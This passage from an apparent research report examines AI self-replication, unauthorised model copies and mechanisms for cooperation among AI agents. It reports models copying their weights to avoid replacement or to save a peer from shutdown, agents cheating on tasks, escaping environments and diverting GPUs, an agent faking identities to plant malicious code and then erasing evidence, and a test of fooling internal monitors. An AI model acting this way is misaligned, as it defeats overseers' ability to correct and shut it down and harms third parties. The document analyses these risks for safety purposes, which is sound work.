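In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B moved through rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, making three new copies in 2 hours and 41 minutes. The researchers gave it one prompt at the start and ended the experiment while the last copy was still working. This shows that such a chain of copies is possible, but a single run can't establish how often it would succeed.

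The targets were easy. Each had one simple flaw, no other defences and the right kind of graphics processor (GPU) to run the model. The researchers had arranged the network so that every copy would find its next target under the same network name. The agents never had to earn money, look for suitable hardware or hide from anyone. In terms of METR's four stages, the experiment tested multiplication thoroughly, tested only the theft of prepared computing power, and left out avoiding shutdown.

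While test scores rose, developers gave replication less weight in their safety rules. Air and colleagues note that Anthropic's policy originally listed autonomous replication among the abilities that would require a higher level of safeguards, ASL-3. The 2024 version treated it as a "checkpoint" that didn't require those safeguards, and the 2026 version dropped it from the ASL-3 thresholds. OpenAI moved replication to a research category, so replication test results no longer decide whether it can release a model.

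### Why a leading model would be harder to copy

The model that completed the chain, Qwen3.6-27B, is small enough to run on a single GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. Barnett puts the weights of the largest open models at about 1 terabyte, which would require thirteen such GPUs. Sending a terabyte takes a little over two hours at 1 gigabit per second and almost a day at 100 megabits per second.

Most machines that an agent could break into would be useless for running a copy of it. An ordinary web server lacks the necessary GPU, and a cluster that could run a leading model is expensive enough that its owner would probably notice if it became busy. An agent might spread a model across several smaller machines or compress the weights, but the copy would then be slower or less capable.

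A closed model would first have to get its weights out of the developer's systems. The developer can limit access to them and watch for large transfers. An open-weight model doesn't have this obstacle. In some runs of the Palisade experiment, the agent downloaded Qwen's weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them from its own machine, although nobody had suggested this.

These obstacles matter less as small models improve. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. He also notes that a model trained on 10,000 or more GPUs can run on a single cluster of a few. If a future model the size of Qwen3.6-27B is as capable as today's leading models, the difficulty of moving a terabyte will do little to stop it from copying itself.

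### Would a model try?

Refusal rates are a poor measure of a model's inclination to copy itself. GPT-5.4 refused more than half the time and Claude Opus 4.6 only a tenth of the time, but both were responding to a person's instruction to hack a server. A model might obey that instruction without any interest in copying itself, or refuse it and still copy itself for its own reasons.

Some researchers have tested whether models try to replicate without being asked. Zhang and colleagues (2025), as summarised by Air and colleagues, found that more than half of the tested models tried to replicate when they controlled a cluster of servers and were under pressure to keep a service running. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, told models they would be replaced, and some tried to copy their weights to another server. In the peer-preservation experiments, models moved the weights of another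 agent that was due for shutdown.

In all these experiments, the researchers gave the model both a reason to copy itself and an easy way to do it. The experiments can show that a model will sometimes copy itself when it has both, but not how often either will arise in ordinary use.

A more capable model isn't necessarily more dangerous. In *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) scored 13 models separately on misaligned motives, harmful capabilities and evasion of monitoring. They multiplied the three scores because they expected control to fail only when all three conditions were present. A model with scores of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 would get a combined score of 0.06, although its average score is 0.57.

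The researchers then ran 400 simulated cases in which a model could pursue a harmful goal while another model checked its record for misconduct. The combined scores predicted the models' average failure rates well (a correlation of 0.84). Some of this correlation was built in, because the scores already included evasion and a model counted as a failure only if it got past the checker.

GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar capabilities, but Gemini failed more often. Huang and colleagues attributed this to differences in how well the two models evaded monitoring, so the comparison doesn't show that Gemini had worse motives. Their results for Qwen are more relevant to motives. When Qwen models reasoned before answering, they scored higher on both capability and misaligned motives. If that is true of other models, the two may increase together.

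### Copies inside AI companies

A copy running inside an AI company would avoid many of the difficulties of escaping. The weights are already there, the company pays for the hardware, and agents have legitimate reasons to start new jobs. But the company owns the machines, so it can switch off any copy it finds.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses whether AI agents used by Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had the means, motive and opportunity to start a rogue deployment between 16 February and 16 March 2026. The four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and told it how they used and monitored the agents.

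The agents' strongest skill was engineering. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), they could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and predicting what an opponent would do, all of which are needed to hide a program from a security team.

METR based its evidence of motive mainly on how agents had behaved in real use and in its own tests, and gave little weight to staged demonstrations. When tasks were hard, agents "routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions" to complete them or appear to have done so. Overreaching includes breaking out of a restricted environment or using resources that were off limits. Agents also cheated on METR's hardest tasks, "often in flagrant and elaborate ways that we believe humans would not consider". 80,000 Hours, which publishes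 research and interviews on AI risk, quotes this passage in its commentary *Landmark new METR report*.

However, METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken such extreme steps to gain long-term power. This significantly limits the evidence for motive, because an agent that cheats to pass a test has a reason to stop once it passes, rather than keep a hidden copy running as an agent that wanted power would have reason to do.

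Cheating could still lead to a rogue deployment if an agent needed more computing power to finish its task. According to Allens' *AI models broke out of a testing environment and attacked a third party* (2026), Alibaba researchers reported in March 2026 that an experimental agent called ROME had diverted GPUs during its training. This may be an early sign, since a hidden copy would need hardware to run on, although diverting hardware isn't the same as starting a copy.

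The agents' opportunity depended on how closely the companies watched them. METR found that real monitoring systems had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but the systems varied in quality and could be disabled or fooled. The most capable models still needed to write out their reasoning to do hard tasks, so a company could probably detect a plot by reading that reasoning.

A METR researcher tested this by working inside Anthropic for several weeks and playing the part of a misbehaving model. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But nobody was monitoring the researcher's notes, and METR believes that monitors reading them would have caught the plan almost immediately. METR concluded that doing the same would be very hard for current models.

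METR judged overall that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but that they could not have hidden one of significant size from an active investigation, or kept it running if the company had made shutting it down a high priority. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months, and tentatively planned a second assessment for late 2026.

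"Active investigation" is an important condition, because a company has to suspect something before it investigates. In the testing incidents that Transformer reviewed, detecting the unwanted behaviour took at least several days, and sometimes weeks or months. A small copy that couldn't survive a search might last for some time if nobody was searching. A large amount of legitimate activity could also make it harder to spot. Transformer reports that OpenAI increased the share of computing power it used for writing internal AI code a hundredfold in six months.

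The companies had considerable influence over what METR could publish. Any of them could have left the exercise without the public finding out, and they could remove non-public information about themselves. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither clearly defensible nor central to the assessment. But unlike in earlier arrangements, the companies had no right to approve the report as a whole, and METR stands by its conclusions.

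### Is the danger overstated?

The objection to calling the July agents "rogue" also applies to claims that models want to escape. A cyber security expert quoted in Loughborough University's *AI models ‘escaping’ test lab isn’t evidence of rogue AI* argues that "capability is not the same thing as intent". Alan Woodward of the University of Surrey told Scientific American that OpenAI's agent had cheated at its task rather than gone rogue.

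This is a fair criticism of anyone who cites the 2026 incidents as proof that models want to escape. The critics could add that the replication tests used willing models and undefended machines, and that METR found no agent seeking long-term power in real use. If each stage of a real escape is much harder than in the tests, the chance of completing them all could be tiny.

AISI's tests in 2026 make it harder to attribute all such behaviour to instructions and weak containment. AISI had deliberately given agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol access to the internet. One agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to persuade a real maintainer to approve the code. When someone noticed the malicious code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered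 taking on a new identity. AISI said it had not previously seen such clear risks from autonomy and deception in the real world without specific prompting.

The agent was not trying to copy itself, so the incident adds no evidence that models tend to copy themselves. But an escaped copy could use the same skills to rent servers or avoid shutdown. Fortune (2026) reports that agents in the AISI tests also wiped evidence of what they had done. METR had found that the agents it assessed in February and March were weak at stealth, so these incidents are a reason to check whether newer models are better at it.

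An agent might also copy itself without any desire to survive, because extra copies help it finish a task. Those copies could be as hard to find as ones made for survival. A person might also deliberately release an AI worm, a program that spreads from machine to machine and can look for new weaknesses as it goes. Air and colleagues treat this as a separate threat. Qwen3.6-27B, a model anyone can download, refused the instruction to hack and copy itself in only 11 of 59 runs.

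## How would unauthorised copies undermine cooperation among other agents?

An unauthorised copy that needed money, hardware or information might try to get them by dealing with other agents. Those agents could safely cooperate with it only if they knew whom they were dealing with and could penalise it for defecting. Copying makes both harder. A copy can change its name, use several names at once or pass for the original. Blocking one copy also does little harm to its controller (the person or AI system directing the copies) if others are still running.

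The argument that unauthorised copies would disrupt cooperation between other agents is mostly theoretical. Researchers have found many suspicious reviews in a public registry of AI agents, but nobody has shown that this kind of disruption by unauthorised copies has happened.

### Discarding a bad name

If an agent defects and returns under a new name, its victim treats it as a stranger. Feldman and Chuang, in *The Evolution of Cooperation under Cheap Pseudonyms*, call this whitewashing. Tit-for-tat players cooperate with strangers, so a whitewasher playing against them gets 5 in every round, the highest payoff in the game.

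Whitewashers also make it harder for cooperation to get started. When defectors keep their names and δ is 0.9, a cluster of tit-for-tat players can spread if about 5% of their interactions are with one another. Against whitewashers, that share rises to a third under Feldman and Chuang's formula, because tit-for-tat players lose to a defector in every round instead of only the first.

The natural defence is to distrust newcomers. Suppose that agents defect on every newcomer for its first k rounds, and that newcomers expect this and defect too. A cheat gains T − R once and then loses R − P in each of k rounds under its new name. Cheating doesn't pay if

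δ + δ² + … + δ^k > (T − R)/(R − P)

With the standard payoffs, the right-hand side is 1. At δ = 0.9, one round of distrust is too little, because 0.9 is less than 1, but two rounds are enough, because 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71. However, every honest newcomer faces the same two rounds of distrust, since nobody can tell it from a cheat with a new name.

| δ | Rounds of distrust needed | Share of an honest newcomer's total payoff lost |
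|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 | 13% |
| 0.7 | 2 | 34% |
| 0.6 | 3 | 52% |
| 0.5 | Permanent | 67% |

A less wasteful way to treat newcomers is to make them "pay their dues" by cooperating with established players who sometimes defect on them. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) describes this solution for a game in which players meet at random, see each other's record and can change names freely. When an established player defects on a cooperating newcomer, it gains some of what the newcomer loses. With the standard payoffs, the pair gets 5 in total instead of the 2 from mutual defection. One round of dues is also enough to deter a cheat at δ = 0.9, because cheating gains it 2, while getting 0 instead of 3 in the next round is a loss of 2.7 after discounting.

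Friedman and Resnick proved that in a large population whose members occasionally make mistakes, no equilibrium does much better than one in which newcomers are distrusted. If agents welcomed newcomers unless somebody had defected in the previous round, newcomers would still almost always face distrust, because when 1,000 agents each make a mistake in 1% of rounds, almost every round contains a defection.

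In their game, dues reduce the average payoff more when players come and go more quickly. The reduction is about 0.5% if 1% of players leave each round and newcomers replace them, and 14% if 25% leave. This matters for AI agents because an instance may last for only one task. A firm that gave each new instance a new name would face dues each time, so it would do better to let its instances share a lasting name.

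Feldman and Chuang found that charging for names can also stop whitewashers from invading a tit-for-tat population, if each new name costs more than (T − R)/δ, which is 2.22 here. They also found that agents relying on reputation could resist whitewashers only if they helped strangers less than half the time, and in some conditions not even then.

A controller might get round the dues by having spare copies build up good records on small deals and saving those names for large ones. A copy would lose at most 4 points from two rounds of distrust at ordinary stakes, but gain 20 by cheating on a deal with ten times the stakes. Dues would deter this only if they rose with the size of the deals an agent wanted to make.

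### Using many names at once

*Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026) notes that extra names can also bring influence. Suppose the four firms that share a register of fraudulent suppliers let any agent join and vote on whom to list. A controller that joins under five names can outvote all four firms, and could then clear a fraudulent supplier or list an honest rival.

This is a Sybil attack, a term Douceur introduced in *The Sybil Attack* (2002). The paper shows that large networks cannot reliably prevent such attacks without a trusted authority to confirm that different names belong to different participants.

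A network could test whether its members are separate computers by requiring each one to solve a puzzle that takes all of an ordinary computer's processing power. But a controller with a thousand times as much computing power could pass as a thousand members. If members don't all have to solve their puzzles at the same time, a single computer could pass as any number of members by solving one puzzle after another.

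Recommendations have a similar weakness. If a newcomer needs ten existing members to vouch for it, a controller with ten accepted names can vouch for as many more as it likes.

One simple program can carry out a Sybil attack by using many names, but AI copies could make those names more convincing because each copy could hold its own conversations and do real work. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, warns that one party could pose as many independent sellers to evade competition rules. It also cites a study in which a single persuasive adversary lowered the accuracy of a group of debating agents by 10 to 40 percentage points. Several names backing the same false claim would presumably be even more persuasive.

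### Suspicious reviews in an agent registry

In January 2026, the ERC-8004 protocol introduced public registries where agents can list themselves and receive ratings. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) examined more than 170,000 registrations on three blockchains up to mid-May. They flagged reviewers as probable Sybils (fake identities run by one party) when their first funds came from the same account.

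| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents left with no ratings once flagged reviews are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of raising an agent's average rating to 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

The costs are so low partly because most agents have few ratings, so one more perfect score is often enough. Even an agent with 20 honest ratings averaging 60 could reach 90 with 60 perfect scores, costing about 16 cents on Base. At least 98.7% of the ratings on each blockchain came with no evidence that the reviewer had ever dealt with the agent.

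Shared funding is an imperfect test, because unrelated reviewers might have received their first money from the same service. However, the largest groups also rated many agents with the same scores and labels, which suggests automation. Nothing in the data indicates that AI copies wrote the reviews, and a person could have produced them with a short script.

Xiong and colleagues didn't measure whether anyone lost money by trusting the ratings. There may have been little to lose, since no more than 15% of registered agents on any of the blockchains had a valid listing that offered a service. The registry is good evidence that a reputation system can fail when names and reviews cost almost nothing, but little evidence of how much cooperation suffers as a result.

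Counting names is also a poor way to find Sybil attacks. According to Reid and colleagues, security researchers identified only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, or about 90 agents per person. But a person can have good reasons to run many agents.

### Acting in the original's name

An unauthorised copy of firm A's purchasing agent would write like the original and might have its notes and passwords. *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2026) points out that some systems recognise an agent by its place in a workflow, so the copy would not have to prove its identity to them. Cryptographic signatures like those OpenAI's agents adopted in July would help only if the copy lacked the original's private key.

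If the copy cheats B, B will blame A. Suppose B uses permanent retaliation, and there is a 10% chance after each round that the copy will defect on B in A's name. At δ = 0.9, A's expected payoff from always cooperating falls from 30 to 20.5.

A still has a reason to be honest, because defecting would bring it only 14. In this example, defecting becomes the better choice only when the chance of impersonation exceeds 44% per round. A few impostors could therefore do a lot of damage to honest agents without making it rational for those agents to cheat.

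B could forgive defections that might be the copy's work, but then A could cheat and blame the copy. If B excuses half of A's defections for this reason, the effect is the same as if B noticed only half of them, and the lowest δ that supports cooperation rises from 0.5 to 0.67.

A copy can also make promises in A's name. B might deliver goods on credit, then find that firm A never agreed to the deal and that it can't recover its losses from the copy, which has no address or assets. Or B might hold firm A responsible. Reid and colleagues note that the actions of rogue copies can still be attributed to the organisation that first deployed the agent, even though nobody there oversees the copies. Either outcome would make firms more reluctant to let agents close deals without human approval.

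Firm A would also struggle to prove that the problem was over. Barnett describes verifying the deletion of model weights as an unsolved problem. A could change its passwords and keys, but B would have to take its word that no copy remained.

The damage could spread to firms that have nothing to do with A. If agents trust one another because they run on the same model, one defecting copy gives them reason to trust every instance less. The copy might also pass a similarity test despite having different instructions.

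### Which copies would spread?

Unauthorised copies might become less cooperative over time even if the first ones behaved well. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that competition would tend to favour selfish AI systems. Natural selection requires only that systems vary, they pass on their traits and some traits help them spread. Hendrycks focused mainly on systems that companies and armed forces deploy, but the same reasoning applies to unauthorised copies.

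Suppose most copies increase in number by 2% a day, while a variant that steals more computing power increases by 5%. If the variant starts as 1% of the population, it will make up half after about 160 days. At 3% a day, this would take about 470 days.

Copies may vary too little in their weights for selection to matter, since copying a file normally reproduces it exactly and a random error is more likely to damage a model than to make it better at stealing. But copies can also have different instructions, tools and saved notes, and could pass these on to new copies. Pal and colleagues found that even a one-line difference in instructions can matter.

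Another objection is that developers do most of the selecting, because they decide which models to train and release and can favour honest ones. This is a good reason to doubt that authorised instances will evolve as Hendrycks fears. It is less convincing for escaped copies, because developers determine their starting point but not which of them survive.

Selection can favour cooperative copies, because a copy that cheats its hosting company may lose its server. In Zúñiga Bolívar's simulations, cooperative strategies usually won from an even start because they retaliated against aggressive ones. Copies that can change their names would escape much of that retaliation, so selection among them is more likely to favour cheats. Efforts to shut copies down would also favour those that are best at hiding.

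### Would unauthorised copies help authorised instances or compete with them?

There seem to be no direct tests of how authorised instances treat an unauthorised copy of the same model, and related evidence is mixed. In the peer-preservation experiments, some models moved another agent's weights to save it from shutdown, but the o3 agents in Yadav and colleagues' experiment often withheld information from one another.

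An unauthorised copy may be able to get help from agents that have no loyalty to it. In July, OpenAI's agents accepted assignments from other agents and rarely checked who they were. An authorised instance might similarly help a copy that claimed to be a colleague, believing this was part of its job.

If authorised instances cooperate with an unauthorised copy, they can give it things it lacks, such as a budget and legitimate access to the operator's systems. They might start jobs for it or approve its code. The operator then couldn't rely on instances of the same model to search for copies. Deleting the copy wouldn't be enough, because the instances that helped it could start another. The operator would also have to examine what its authorised instances had been doing.

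The operator is in a better position if authorised instances and unauthorised copies compete for computing power. A processor that runs a copy isn't available for authorised work, so an instance whose task is running slowly has a reason to report the copy. But unauthorised copies would also compete with one another for machines, and those that ran short would have more reason to break into other companies' systems.

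An operator shouldn't count on rivalry to expose every copy. A copy that took 10 of 1,000 processors would reduce the others' share by only 1%, which they might not notice. It could also offer an authorised instance some of its hardware in return for silence. If an instance did report a copy, the copy could accuse that instance of being the impostor. The operator would then need its own reliable record of which instances it had started.

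## Which measures sustain cooperation among AI agents, and where do they fail?

An operator with a reliable record of its own instances can expose an impostor, but the record gives another firm's agent no reason to cooperate. Creating that reason requires a change to the rules under which the agents interact. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares four such changes, called cooperation mechanisms. They don't depend on agents being kind, and agents remain free to defect under all four.

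### Repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts

When agents interact repeatedly or have reputations, a defector faces retaliation from the same partner (direct reciprocity) or from new partners who can see its record (indirect reciprocity).

A mediator is a third party that makes the move for any agent that asks it to. Agents know its whole plan in advance. Suppose a mediator cooperates for both purchasing agents if both delegate to it, but defects for an agent that delegates alone. The table shows A's payoff.

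| | B delegates | B defects itself | B cooperates itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| A delegates | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| A defects itself | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| A cooperates itself | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Delegating to the mediator is never worse for A than the alternatives, and it is strictly better than them if B delegates too. The same is true for B, so both can delegate and get 3 each, even if they meet only once. The mediator would also protect B from an unauthorised copy, which could get at most 1 by refusing to delegate when B delegates.

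But both agents have to trust the mediator, and it has to control their moves. In the exchange of notes, the mediator could hold both files and release them together. It would also need some way to tell real notes from doctored ones.

A contract changes the payoffs by making one agent pay another for certain moves. Tewolde and colleagues prove that all four mechanisms can support full cooperation among self-interested players, as long as repeated games are likely enough to continue. But everyone defecting is also an equilibrium under each mechanism, so only experiments can show which outcome language models will reach.

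### How much the models cooperated

The six models in the experiment were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. They played the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game and two less familiar games.

In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a price from $2 to $5. If the prices differ, the player with the lower price gets that price plus $2 and the other gets the lower price minus $2, so each wants to undercut the other slightly. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest more money with another, who decides at the same time whether to share the returns.

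The researchers told every model to maximise its own points. For mediation and contracts, each agent proposed a design, the agents voted, and they all played under the winning design. The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved, with mutual defection as 0% and full cooperation as 100%.

| | No mechanism | Repetition | Reputation | Mediation | Contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
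| Prisoner's dilemma | 10% | 77% | 41% | 83% | 84% |
| Public goods game | 3% | 33% | 17% | 47% | 88% |
| Traveller's dilemma | 6% | 36% | 4% | 67% | 71% |
| Trust game | 9% | 89% | 67% | 81% | 78% |
| Average | 7% | 59% | 32% | 70% | 80% |
| Average after selection | 2% | 99% | Not tested | 100% | 100% |

Without a mechanism, only the oldest model, GPT-4o, cooperated often. Contracts had the best average, largely because of their results in the public goods game. Repetition did slightly better than contracts in the trust game but much worse with three players, where an agent can't retaliate against a free-rider without also hurting the third player. Each combination of models played only three times, so the averages are more reliable than the results for any particular pair.

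Changing partners removed almost half of the cooperation that repetition had produced. One reason is that the models cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no record yet, so an agent gained little by building a good record.

When the models also saw how their partner's earlier partners had behaved, the average fell from 32% to 23%. In theory, this information should help, because it lets an agent tell a partner that defected without cause from one that was punishing a defector.

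Tewolde and colleagues then simulated users who keep switching to the models that earn most. With no mechanism, this switching drove out the more cooperative models and lowered everyone's earnings. Under repetition, mediation and contracts it had the opposite effect, because models that defected or failed to delegate earned less and lost users. The simulation can't include the reputation games because they don't provide the results for fixed match-ups that it needs.

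This is encouraging for operators that choose agents by their earnings. But the simulation only changed the popularity of six existing models. A developer under the same pressure could train a new model to look for gaps in contracts. Tewolde and colleagues leave tests of purpose-built agents to future work.

Contracts also moved points between players, sometimes unfairly, and an agent that accepts a bad contract can end up worse off than if nobody had cooperated. In the public goods game, Claude averaged 0.85 points under contracts, less than the 1 point it would have had if everyone had defected. Qwen averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 from full cooperation. Both averages varied widely between repeats.

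### How large a penalty has to be

Suppose A and B sign a contract under which an agent that sends doctored notes pays a penalty f. If B sends real notes, A gets 3 by cooperating and 5 − f by defecting, so f has to be at least 2. If B sends doctored notes, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 − f by defecting, so f has to be at least 1. To make cooperation at least as good in both cases, the contract needs

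f ≥ the larger of T − R and P − S

which is 2 with the standard payoffs. Any penalty above 2 makes cooperation strictly better whatever B does. The threshold is the same if the penalty goes to the other agent instead of a third party. In the *CoopEval* experiments, penalties went to the other players and the prisoner's dilemma paid 3, 2, 1 and 0, so a penalty of 1 would have been enough.

If B can prove only a quarter of defections, the penalty has to be four times as large, or 8, which is more than either agent can earn from the exchange.

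The contract also works only if somebody can collect on it. An unauthorised copy has no legal owner for B to sue, and if it has no assets either, it still gets 5 by defecting. If it has assets worth 1.5, it can lose no more than that, so defecting still brings it at least 3.5. A worthless contract can be worse for B than none, because B might rely on it, send real notes and get 0 instead of 1.

B could instead ask for a deposit of at least 2 and have a third party hold it until the exchange is over. B would then not need to know who the other agent was. But someone would still have to prove the defection, and if a quarter of defections were detected, the deposit would also have to be 8. Small honest firms might not be able to tie up that much money in every deal.

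### Identifiers for agents

Most other measures depend on knowing which agent did what. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) proposed giving each AI instance its own identifier, linked to information such as its past incidents, the system it runs on, the instance that started it and any instances it started.

In one example from Chan and colleagues, a user's agent starts several other agents, through different AI companies, to make scam calls. The telephone company records each caller's ID, and the police follow the links back to the first agent and its user. Chan and colleagues concede that the police might be able to do this without IDs, but more slowly, by tracing internet addresses. Their examples are hypothetical, so they illustrate what IDs are for but aren't evidence that IDs reduce harm.

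An ID is useful only if it belongs to the instance presenting it. An unauthorised copy of firm A's agent might attach the original's ID to its own messages. Chan and colleagues suggest linking IDs to outputs cryptographically, but people could still lend their IDs to others.

A harder problem is that the scheme relies on the company that runs the system to issue the ID. People who run a model on their own hardware have no such company, and neither does an escaped copy. Banks and other important services could refuse agents without IDs, but this would also shut out people who run their own models for good reasons. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend limited trials in which services might slow down agents without IDs but would still admit them, so an escaped copy could keep operating, though with less reach.

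IDs also threaten privacy. Anyone who records an agent's ID across many services could learn a lot about its user, as advertisers do with cookies, and a government could force a company to name the user. Flanagan (2026) raises the same concern in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, written after a meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, where participants were still debating agent identification.

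### Standards in 2026

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began work on identifying AI agents in 2026. Its draft, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), concentrated on agents inside companies. It left "external agents from untrusted sources" out of the first stage, although these are the agents a firm most needs to identify when it deals with strangers.

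In October, Booth (2026) presented ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, they require each agent to have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and access that is minimal, temporary and revocable. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet all ten, so they are more a plan than a finished standard.

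*AIP* (2026), a proposal for an identity protocol, cites a 2025 security scan of about 2,000 servers that connect agents to tools, which found that none checked who was using them. The main protocol for these connections has since added an authorisation standard, but it is optional. Agents may also skip checks that are available to them. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) describes an experiment in which language-model agents could verify each other's credentials but occasionally agreed not to.

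Knowing who an agent is doesn't settle whether it may close a particular deal. Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do* reports a World Bank specialist's assessment of what existing public systems can establish:

| What a service needs to know | Existing systems |
|---|---|
| Who approved the action | Strong |
| Whom the agent is acting for | Partial |
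| Whether someone may represent a company | Weak |
| Whether this action is within the agent's authority | Still to be built |

*Provable Authority* (2026) describes a Google payment protocol that records a user's permission as a signed mandate tied to the contents of a specific transaction. If firm B accepted only deals with such a mandate, an unauthorised copy of firm A's agent could no longer make promises to B in A's name without A's signing key.

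Even a genuine, authorised agent might defect. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) separates an agent's identity from evidence of its reliability. For cooperation, that evidence matters at least as much as identity, but it is out of date as soon as an operator changes the agent's instructions.

### Sanctions by institutions

An institution such as a marketplace or a regulator can fine or exclude a defector on the victim's behalf. This suits large groups, where retaliation by individual members works badly. The evidence from language models is mixed, since o3-mini agents that could punish one another sometimes ended up worse off than they would have been with no cooperation.

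Institutions also punish the wrong agents. Suppose a marketplace imposes a fine of f on 25% of the agents that defect and, by mistake, on 5% of those that cooperate. When B cooperates, A expects 3 − 0.05f from cooperating and 5 − 0.25f from defecting. The fine therefore has to be at least 10 for A to do as well by cooperating as by defecting, and at a fine of 10, agents that cooperate lose an average of 0.5 per exchange to mistaken fines.

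If impostors raise the share of wrongly fined agents to 15%, the fine has to be at least 20, and honest agents lose an average of 3 per exchange. This cancels everything they gain from cooperating, and they would do better if there were no fines and every agent defected. Chan and colleagues warn that users who lack the money or expertise to defend themselves could be falsely accused, and advise investigators not to treat an ID as conclusive evidence.

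### Liability of operators

Fining an agent makes little sense unless the fine falls on someone who can change its behaviour. If the law makes operators pay for the harm their agents do, they have a reason to instruct their agents to be honest and to check that they are. No one has reported testing whether this makes language-model agents more cooperative. The mechanism is plausible, since changing an agent's instructions can greatly affect how often it defects.

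The law on AI agents was still unsettled in 2026. In Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*, the payments lawyer Judie Rinearson says protection against fraudulent purchases by agents currently comes from credit card regulations. A large body of law covers delegation, but legislators and courts developed it for human representatives such as estate agents.

Liability, like a contractual penalty, can't cost a developer more than it has. Suppose a security upgrade costs $1 million and reduces the chance that someone steals a developer's model from 2% to 1%. If the stolen copies would do $500 million of damage, the upgrade is worth $5 million to society. But to a developer with only $50 million in assets, it is worth just $500,000, which is less than it costs. Compulsory insurance would help if insurers could estimate the risk, but nobody has enough experience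 of escaped copies to do this well.

It is also unclear who should pay for the harm a copy causes. Holding the original operator responsible in every case would encourage it to protect the weights, but would also give it a reason to hide a theft. Holding it responsible only when it was careless would leave some victims without compensation. Reducing the operator's liability if it reports a theft promptly might be a reasonable compromise. For a model that anyone can download, there may be no operator to hold responsible.

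### Measures that also help cartels

Tewolde and colleagues warn that cooperation among agents can be collusion. They describe the traveller's dilemma as a game between two sellers setting prices, in which the cooperative outcome is for both to charge the most. Contracts raised the models' result from 6% to 71% of the possible gain, which in a real market would seriously harm customers. The models saw only neutral labels for their moves, so they had no reason to think of price-fixing.

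The other measures can also support both cooperation and collusion. Memory lets agents reward honest partners, but also remember who undercut an agreed price. Agents can use a message channel to share delivery records or propose a cartel. Reputation helps agents find reliable partners, both for honest trade and for price-fixing.

Enforceable contracts could be especially useful to a cartel. In the earlier example of three drinks sellers, a seller gained $38.10 on the day it undercut the others. An automatic penalty of $40 a day would make undercutting unprofitable, and the cartel would no longer need price wars to deter it. Courts generally refuse to enforce price-fixing agreements, but a program that holds the sellers' deposits would pay out whether or not the agreement was legal.

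Taking these abilities away would also stop much useful cooperation. A narrower approach is to restrict what agents share and with whom. The two purchasing agents could exchange delivery records but not prices. Each firm would still learn which suppliers are slow, but the agents would find it harder to agree on what to pay. The firms could also keep the messages for a competition authority to inspect. Restricting what agents share works only if someone can identify in advance which information is harmless, and it doesn't stop sellers from learning to keep prices high without exchanging messages.

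After the events of July 2026, OpenAI maintains in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that communication between agents is not a problem in itself, and it continues to train and deploy agents that work together. It announced stronger isolation for agents meant to work alone and training that teaches models to distrust unauthorised instructions. It is also rewarding models for stopping safely when a task is broken or impossible.

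The last change may be the most promising, because it reduces the motive for harmful teamwork without discouraging useful teamwork. An agent that can report an impossible task without losing its reward has less need for accomplices. Teaching agents to distrust others is harder to get right, since an agent with too little suspicion will take orders from a stranger and one with too much will ignore a colleague's genuine request.

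If OpenAI is right that training the models to collaborate led to the unauthorised communication, the models had not learned the limits of permitted cooperation. The new training was still under way when OpenAI announced it, so it is too early to say whether it will teach them those limits.

### Protecting model weights

The measures discussed so far deal mainly with how agents treat one another, but governments and developers can also try to prevent unauthorised copies or limit their spread. An escape requires someone to obtain the weights, so if nothing else changes, making them ten times harder to steal makes an escape about ten times less likely. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was tightening access to its weights as part of a larger security programme.

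Such programmes are expensive. OpenAI reports that its work after the incident, which included pausing some training, brought significant costs and research delays. Better security at one developer protects everyone, but rivals that don't pay for it can release their next models sooner. Developers therefore face another social dilemma and might underinvest in security even if they would all prefer it to be strict. A legal requirement could solve this within one country but wouldn't bind developers elsewhere. It also couldn't secure weights that a developer has already published.

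### Tracking large-scale computing

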